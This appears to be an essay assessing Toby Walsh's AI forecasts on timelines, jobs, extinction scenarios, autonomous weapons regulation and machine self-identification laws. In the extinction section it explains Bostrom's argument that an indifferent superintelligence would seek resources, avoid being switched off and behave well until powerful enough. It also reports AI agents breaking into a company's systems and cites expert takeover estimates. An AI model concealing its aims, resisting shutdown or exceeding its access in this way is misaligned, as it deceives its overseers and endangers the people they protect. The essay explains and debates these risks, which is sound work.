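Recent forecasts give much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) reports that Sentinel, another group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

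These forecasts describe different machines. Hassabis's machine only has to do cognitive work, whereas most of Walsh's "human professions" also require manual work. An AI could replace every AI researcher and still be unable to work as a plumber. So Hassabis could be right about 2029 even if human-level machine intelligence, as Walsh defined it, is still many years off. If AI beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028, the experts Walsh surveyed will have been wrong by more than thirty years.

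The history of these predictions is a reason to be wary of the new ones, and Hassabis has a product to sell. Their one advantage over Walsh's is that we'll know within about three years whether they were badly wrong. Even without them, 2062 looks late as a middle estimate. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had already brought their date forward to 2047, for a harder test, before most of the progress that impressed the forecasters in 2026.

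Walsh has been vague about whether he still stands by the 2062 date. In 2016 he guessed 30 or 40 years, which means 2046 to 2056. In *The World in 2062*, Walsh (2021) counts himself among the researchers who think it "might take between 50 and 100 years before machines match humans". That means 2071 at the earliest, which is later than the date in the title of the book he cites for the estimate. Dao reports that Walsh, in his 2025 history of AI, was sure that scientists would eventually reach that point.

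Walsh's newest book, *God AI*, came out in September 2026. Bill Browne, reviewing it for The Point (2026), writes that Walsh gives several reasons why machines might never become smarter than humans, but expects that they will, "probably within this lifetime". Browne doesn't mention a new year. "Within this lifetime" could mean 2030 or 2062, so the review doesn't show whether Walsh has changed his forecast, or by how much.

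### Ten predictions for 2050

*It's Alive!* closes with ten predictions for 2050. Walsh expects that the law will ban people from driving. People will see a computer doctor every day, and other computers will hire and fire them. They will talk to the rooms they are in. Marilyn Monroe will be back in the movies, a robot will rob a bank, and a team of robots will beat Germany at football. Ships, planes and trains will cross the globe without crews. Computers will make the television news, and people will live on after death as chatbots that talk like them.

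Some of this was already partly true when the book came out, because Amazon had since 2014 been selling a speaker that answers questions. In the passages the NZ Herald quotes, Walsh went further, predicting that the room would understand enough about you to identify which football result you meant. Chatbots can do that now. He also expected the room to recognise your voice before opening your private calendar. That looks like a bad idea today because software can copy a voice from a few seconds of speech.

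Hiring is a similar case. Walsh argued that we already trust computers to match us with a spouse, and that matching people with jobs is probably easier. But a dating site only suggests people and the couple still decide, so his comparison supports using a computer to draw up a shortlist, which many employers already do. His detailed prediction is more modest than its headline. A human still decides whom to hire or fire, while the computer approves holidays, schedules work and rewards performance. Ride-hailing apps were already assigning work and setting pay in 2017. This prediction will probably come true long before 2050, if it hasn't already.

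On health, Walsh pictured a toilet that analyses your waste, a phone that takes selfies to look for skin cancer, and a computer that notices early signs of dementia and Parkinson's. Watches now check their owners' heart rhythm all day, and people ask chatbots about their symptoms, but few bathrooms have a toilet like the one he described. A year after the book, he was less keen on the watches. At a Sydney festival, he warned that the people who wear them often don't own the data, and that advertisers would love to have it because "you can't lie about your heartbeat" (UNSW, 2018).

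Walsh's forecast about Monroe has also partly come true. In 2024 a company demonstrated a digital version of her that holds conversations. But Walsh had more ambitious films in mind, in which you star and the story depends on what you do or say. Studios don't yet make those for a mass audience. The Chinese news agency Xinhua introduced a computer-generated newsreader in 2018, but people wrote its scripts.

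The driving ban is the boldest of the ten forecasts, and Walsh argues for it with accident figures. About 33,000 people were dying on American roads each year, or some 630 a week. If a full Boeing 747 crashed every week, he wrote, we would be clamouring for airline safety to be improved. He blamed drivers for about 95% of accidents, but removing them wouldn't necessarily prevent that many, since software errors can also cause accidents. Driverless cars now carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, so the technology is well ahead of a 2050 schedule. However, no country has banned human driving, and safer cars alone won't bring about a ban, because voters who like driving would also have to accept it.

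Overall, Walsh was too cautious about what computers would do on a screen, as were the AI researchers surveyed in 2016, who expected machines to write high-school essays by 2026. ChatGPT was doing so by the end of 2022. But the researchers also expected machines to handle telephone banking by 2022, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which graded their forecasts and called the grading "hard and subjective", did not count that as achieved.

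### Work

*2062* is more cautious about jobs than about dates. "We have no real idea about the number of jobs at risk", Walsh writes in a passage quoted by Mal Warwick on Books. A machine that can do a low-paid job may cost more than the person doing it now, so estimates like Frey and Osborne's, which consider only what machines could do, are of little use for predicting what employers will buy.

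In interviews about the book, Walsh was less careful, sometimes too pessimistic and sometimes too optimistic. In 2019 he warned DW of an underclass that nobody would employ, because machines would do all the work and a few people would own the machines. Six months later he told BETA that he didn't think jobs were going to disappear and that there would always be plenty of work. He said people would need to retrain, and children then in kindergarten might have a dozen or more jobs in their careers. He argued that new technology keeps creating occupations nobody had imagined, such as smartphone app developer, which hadn't existed twelve years earlier.

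This argument is hard to reconcile with the date in his book's title. In the past, new occupations kept people employed because machines couldn't do the new jobs. If machines can do most professions by 2062, when a child who was in kindergarten in 2020 will be about 47, they can probably do most of the new ones as well. Walsh acknowledged the difficulty in his survey paper, where he wrote that we are likely to have "fewer and fewer advantages over the machines". By 2023 he was putting it more strongly, telling an interviewer, according to Ashoka University, that something was "fundamentally different from the past", because earlier machines had mostly taken over manual jobs and the new ones do mental work.

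Walsh suggests two ways people could keep some jobs. He expects people to pay extra for things made by humans, as they already do for handmade bread and beer. He also argues that we can refuse to give machines certain jobs, such as deciding whether to send someone to prison, however good the machines become. Both ideas seem right, but it's hard to see these kinds of work employing most of a workforce.

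The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026) found that American employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that Canada's statistics office found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much, and that young people there were also getting fewer jobs in work that AI hardly touches. Walsh was right that nobody could say what the net effect would be, and it remains unclear eight years later.

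Walsh was less accurate about which workers automation would affect first. In *2062*, he predicts that most truck, taxi and Uber drivers will be in trouble, perhaps in the near future. Frey and Osborne had named skilled use of the hands and senses, creativity, and social intelligence as three things that protect a job from automation. Creativity has given weak protection, much less than manual skill, because software now writes and draws well enough to compete for paid work.

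In 2017 Walsh still listed common sense reasoning and understanding language among the things AI struggled with. In August 2026 he told the Walsroder Zeitung (*KI-Experte Toby Walsh*, 2026) that AI helps him review the literature and prove theorems, and that scientists who don't use it won't be able to compete.

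## Extinction, killer robots and regulation

Most of the dangers in *2062* are ones that "stupid AI" already poses, and Walsh wants governments to deal with these first. Mal Warwick on Books lists growing inequality, drones that kill the wrong people, constant surveillance, police software that learns from records of past discrimination, and the automation of professional jobs.

Extinction is low on Walsh's list of concerns. He cites a 2017 survey in which fifty Nobel laureates ranked nine threats above AI, including nuclear war, ignorance and Donald Trump. The survey is weak support because there is no Nobel prize for computing, and a ranking doesn't show how likely any of the threats is.

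His doubt about runaway growth is a better reason, because slow improvement would give people time to notice problems and fix them. But a machine could be dangerous without improving itself, so Walsh also needs to explain why a very intelligent machine wouldn't kill us. He tried to in September 2026.

### Five ways to kill everyone

That month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next ten years at more than 10%. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts worry that AI could cause a catastrophe if people use it as a weapon or lose control of it. Walsh responded on the Australian Human Rights Institute's site with *How would AI actually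 kill all humans?*, which arranges five scenarios from the vaguest to the most precise. He thinks this order also runs from the least to the most probable.

In the vaguest scenario, a superintelligence kills us in a way we can't foresee, just as a dog can't imagine thermonuclear war. Walsh finds this argument annoying, with reason, because nothing could count against it. But he replies only that superintelligence is "perhaps some distance away", and then admits that AI has just solved one of the seven most challenging problems in mathematics. The argument also has more substance than he suggests, because we can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing how it will come about, as when an amateur expects to lose to a chess grandmaster.

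His second scenario is Bostrom's story of a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips. Without malice, it turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. Walsh says the story "confuses intelligence with power". The machine would need planning permission for its factories, interest groups would take it to court, and activists would stand in front of the bulldozers. He argues that such friction stops even very intelligent people from imposing their will on everyone else.

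Walsh is right that clever people rarely run the world, but Bostrom didn't assume that intelligence brings power automatically. In *Superintelligence*, he argued that a machine could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, and that almost any goal is easier to reach if the machine has more resources and nobody can switch it off. A machine that didn't care about us would therefore have a reason to seek power, and to behave well until it had enough. Friction works less well against someone who applies for one ordinary factory at a time than against someone who announces a plan to cover the planet with factories.

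Friction is also weaker on a computer network than on a building site. In July 2026 AI agents broke into another company's computer systems. They didn't need a permit, and protesters couldn't have blocked them. Some friction came after the break-in, when people discovered and investigated it. One break-in is far less serious than human extinction, but it suggests that Walsh chose his examples from the places where institutions are strongest.

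Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* reports that Walsh takes the next two scenarios more seriously. An AI could design a bioweapon, and Walsh cites Stanford researchers who used a model trained on genetic sequences to design 16 new viruses, which a mail-order lab made for a couple of hundred thousand dollars. He is reassured that a virus that kills its hosts quickly has less time to spread. COVID-19 killed less than 1% of humanity. But this limits only diseases that kill quickly. HIV spread around the world because people who had it stayed well for years, and before treatment existed, it killed nearly all of them.

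An AI could also start a nuclear war by getting into command systems or feeding the military false intelligence. Armed forces are supposed to keep command systems off the internet, but the Stuxnet worm reached Iran's isolated centrifuges in 2010 on a USB drive. The Free Press Journal also lists social disruption through misinformation among Walsh's scenarios, which would require only the AI we already have.

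The best support for Walsh comes from researchers at RAND, an American think tank, who described their work in Scientific American. They asked whether an AI could kill us using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change, not whether it would want to. They concluded that killing every human would be very hard, though not quite impossible, and that nuclear weapons wouldn't do it. This argument is stronger than the one about planning permission because it assumes the AI is hostile.

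But extinction is only one kind of existential risk. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. People could survive a takeover and never regain control, so the difficulty of killing every human is no reason to worry less about one.

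Hubinger's and Christiano's estimates, like Walsh's confidence, are personal judgements that nobody can check against past cases. Even if Hubinger's estimate is ten times too high, a 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, which is more than enough to justify working on the problem now. Walsh's ranking is a reasonable guide to which laws to pass first, but it doesn't show that governments can put off dealing with the risk of extinction.

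### The case for banning killer robots

Walsh's own chapter on war contains a good argument against relying on friction. *Regulating the Third Revolution in Warfare*, an edited extract from *2062* published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, makes his case for a ban on killer robots. It starts with the Predator, a drone that flies itself much of the time while a soldier decides whether to fire its missiles. Replacing that soldier with a computer is a small technical step, and Walsh thought it was already possible in 2018.

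Armies have good reasons to take that step. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that picks its own targets doesn't need the link. It also doesn't need a pilot, food, pay, sleep or evacuation. Once one army has such weapons, Walsh expects others to build better ones, in an arms race. This race drives the exponential growth he predicts in "Schwarzenegger's law", named after the actor who played the Terminator. The prediction is consistent with his doubts about runaway machine intelligence, because here people make the improvements and rival armies pay them to do it.

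The most important step in Walsh's argument is that autonomous weapons are weapons of mass destruction, because one programmer could control thousands of them. Anyone who wanted to do harm on a large scale used to need an army, and had to train it, feed it and persuade it to follow orders. He argues that autonomous weapons are also easier to get than nuclear bombs, since a "modest bank balance" would be enough, while nuclear bombs require a state's resources and fissile material. Terrorists could use them on civilians, and dictators on their own people. He calls them the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear weapons.

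He also argues on moral grounds that we give up part of our humanity when we let a machine decide who lives. The practical argument is stronger, because it would hold even if the machines made those decisions well. Walsh writes that the machines would "obey every order to the letter", so what they do depends on who gives the orders. If soldiers' reluctance to obey helps restrain tyrants, it is also part of the friction that is supposed to restrain a superintelligent machine. There would be much less of that friction in a world full of weapons that obey whoever controls their software.

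Walsh put this case to governments through two open letters. The first, in July 2015, called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", and more than 2,700 AI and robotics researchers signed it within weeks. In the second, in August 2017, Walsh and 116 founders of robotics and AI companies he had gathered asked the United Nations to protect people from these weapons. Elon Musk signed it, agreeing with Walsh about this danger even though only Musk feared superintelligence. In *Beware the Killer Robots* (2017), Walsh wrote that an arms race would end in something like the world of *The Terminator*. But the danger begins with much simpler machines, and in 2015 he was already warning about swarms of armed quadcopters, using technology that was almost on sale in hardware stores.

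### Four objections

Walsh thinks the most challenging objection is that robots could fight more ethically than people do. The technology journalist Evan Ackerman argued this after the first letter. Someone who had refused to sign the letter made the same argument in The Conversation's *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots*, and wanted AI researchers to build ethics into such weapons, starting from the Australian Defence Force manual. Gizmodo replied that Ackerman had considered only robots that stay within their ethical programming.

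In *Why we should ban killer robots* (2015), Walsh says that robots can't yet tell combatants from civilians or judge whether an attack is proportionate, and that it will take decades to teach them. Even then, someone could hack them. In the later book *2062*, he expects researchers to succeed eventually, so in the long run this argument depends on the risk of hacking. People can hijack remotely piloted drones too, but a single attack might take over thousands of autonomous weapons at once.

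He also cites leaked American military documents, according to which nearly nine in ten people killed by drone strikes were not the intended target. He expects the figure to get worse without a human making the final decision. However, it covers only five months of one campaign in Afghanistan. Humans also made all of those decisions, so the figure could equally support the view that machines would do better.

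Another objection is that robots would fight only other robots. Walsh says he hears this often, but doesn't say from whom. He answers that people now fight wars in towns rather than on a separate battlefield, and that terrorists won't agree to a contest between machines. This seems decisive. Even if two robot armies did meet in a desert, the winner could still threaten the losing side's people.

The philosopher Jai Galliott objected that such weapons already exist, citing the Phalanx, a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship. Walsh replied in The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly* that the letter covered only offensive weapons, and that anti-personnel mines existed before governments banned them. The second point is good, but the first is weaker because his example of an offensive weapon is a Samsung sentry robot that guards the border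 between North and South Korea, which most people would call defensive. A ban on weapons that target people would be easier to apply than a ban on offensive ones, since it would cover the sentry but not the Phalanx.

Galliott also called UN bans "virtually useless", and Jude made a similar complaint in his review of *2062*. Walsh points to blinding lasers, which China and the United States had both developed before the ban, yet no arms company sells them and nobody uses them in war. Countries have destroyed more than 40 million landmines since a 1997 treaty banned them, although some armies still lay them. Walsh thinks a partly effective ban is worth having because stigma deters even some of those who never signed.

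But armies could do without blinding lasers. Autonomous weapons would be harder to give up, because they offer generals the advantages that Walsh himself lists. They would also be harder to inspect, since a software update could turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one. Walsh says that other weapons can deter violators of a ban, as they do with chemical weapons. Deterrence works less well if the violator gains enough of an advantage to win the war. Walsh's argument is stronger when he asks his critics where they think an arms race would end. Galliott preferred practical regulation to a total ban, but regulation also requires rivals to cooperate.

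### Where the UN talks stand

Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states and a separate protocol for each kind of weapon it covers, including blinding lasers. In 2023 the members asked a group of experts to draft the elements of an agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. By September 2026 more than 70 states thought the draft was good enough to start negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

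Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that all 128 accepted a text that month that defines the weapons. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the text asks states to keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, area and time of operation, and make it possible to switch them off where feasible. It leaves out weapons that attack a specific target at a time chosen by a person, and it contains no agreed prohibitions.

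In October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge members to move on to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. In 2015 Walsh had listed the US Department of Defense among the supporters of a ban, adding "for the time being".

The members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol. The United States, the largest military power, wanted a non-binding document, which it said would be easier to update and quicker to apply. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, which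 is close to Ackerman's objection.

Because the conference works by consensus, neither side could win. The experts will meet for ten days a year, write a document, and recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the Swiss foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that behave unpredictably, and to restrict the rest.

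Walsh's side has gained many supporters. A few years after the first letter, Walsh and Peralta, in *Killer robots*, counted 28 nations in favour of a pre-emptive ban. The 98 nations of 2026 want binding rules, which may stop short of a ban, and several of the states with the most advanced weapons are not among them. A ban can also no longer be pre-emptive, because countries already use weapons that choose their own targets. The supporters could write a treaty outside the convention, as governments did with landmines. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined, and it would test Walsh's theory that stigma restrains the others.

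### Machines that must identify themselves

Walsh has had more success with a smaller idea, the "Turing red flag law", which appears in *Turing's Red Flag* (2015) and in his first book. It would require designers to make an autonomous system hard to mistake for anything else, and the system to identify itself at the start of any interaction. The name refers to a British law of 1865 that required someone to walk in front of every motor vehicle with a red flag. Walsh admits that the 1865 law was too strict and that it suited the railways, but he likes the principle that people deserve a warning while a technology is new.

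Walsh considers four cases in which people may need to know that they are dealing with a machine. Driverless cars might carry special plates or a flashing magenta light, so that other drivers know what to expect. Voice assistants should identify themselves as computers. When Walsh asked Apple's Siri whether it was a computer, it replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" its existential status. Online poker players should know if an opponent is a program. Walsh finds computer-generated text a harder case, because few readers need a warning on a table of share prices, though they might want one on a match report.

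Walsh also discusses the law's drawbacks. Robots that pass for human might make better companions for old people, and the law would interfere with Turing's own test. When some people said it was too early to worry, Walsh replied that the dangerous years are those when a technology is new, and that computers were already fooling people. He had once mistaken a person's work for a computer's himself. He was explaining to a friend how a self-service checkout probably recognised fruit when the friend pointed to a screen showing that a human operator was doing it.

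The European Union's AI Act now requires much of what Walsh proposed. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that users are informed, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. Companies must also put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text, with a later deadline for older systems. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose it. AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest must also be disclosed, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

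Walsh's law is broader in some ways. It also covers machines' interactions with other machines, whereas the Act's duty covers only people. Under his law, a program you send to buy a car could detect whether it is negotiating with another program. The Act would probably require disclosure for his example of a football commentator who sounds like Lionel Messi. But for piano music in the style of Chopin, a machine-readable mark that radio listeners wouldn't hear might be enough.

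The bigger difference is that the Act doesn't require a notice when a reasonably well-informed person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI. Walsh was worried about people who aren't well informed, such as his five-year-old daughter, who had a doll that answered questions through Siri, and dementia patients with a robot seal. Under the Act, companies should take the context into account, so a toy maker can't assume that its customers are adults. Still, a simple rule that machines always identify themselves would protect less informed people better, though it would also require some notices that nobody needs.

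By September 2026 people were calling for much stronger measures, including a slowdown in AI research. Walsh's article that month relied on older kinds of regulation: planning rules and courts stop his paperclip machine. Those rules work only if governments keep them and apply them to the companies that build AI. His confidence that we will survive therefore depends partly on politicians, and he told DW in 2019 that politicians had completely failed us.
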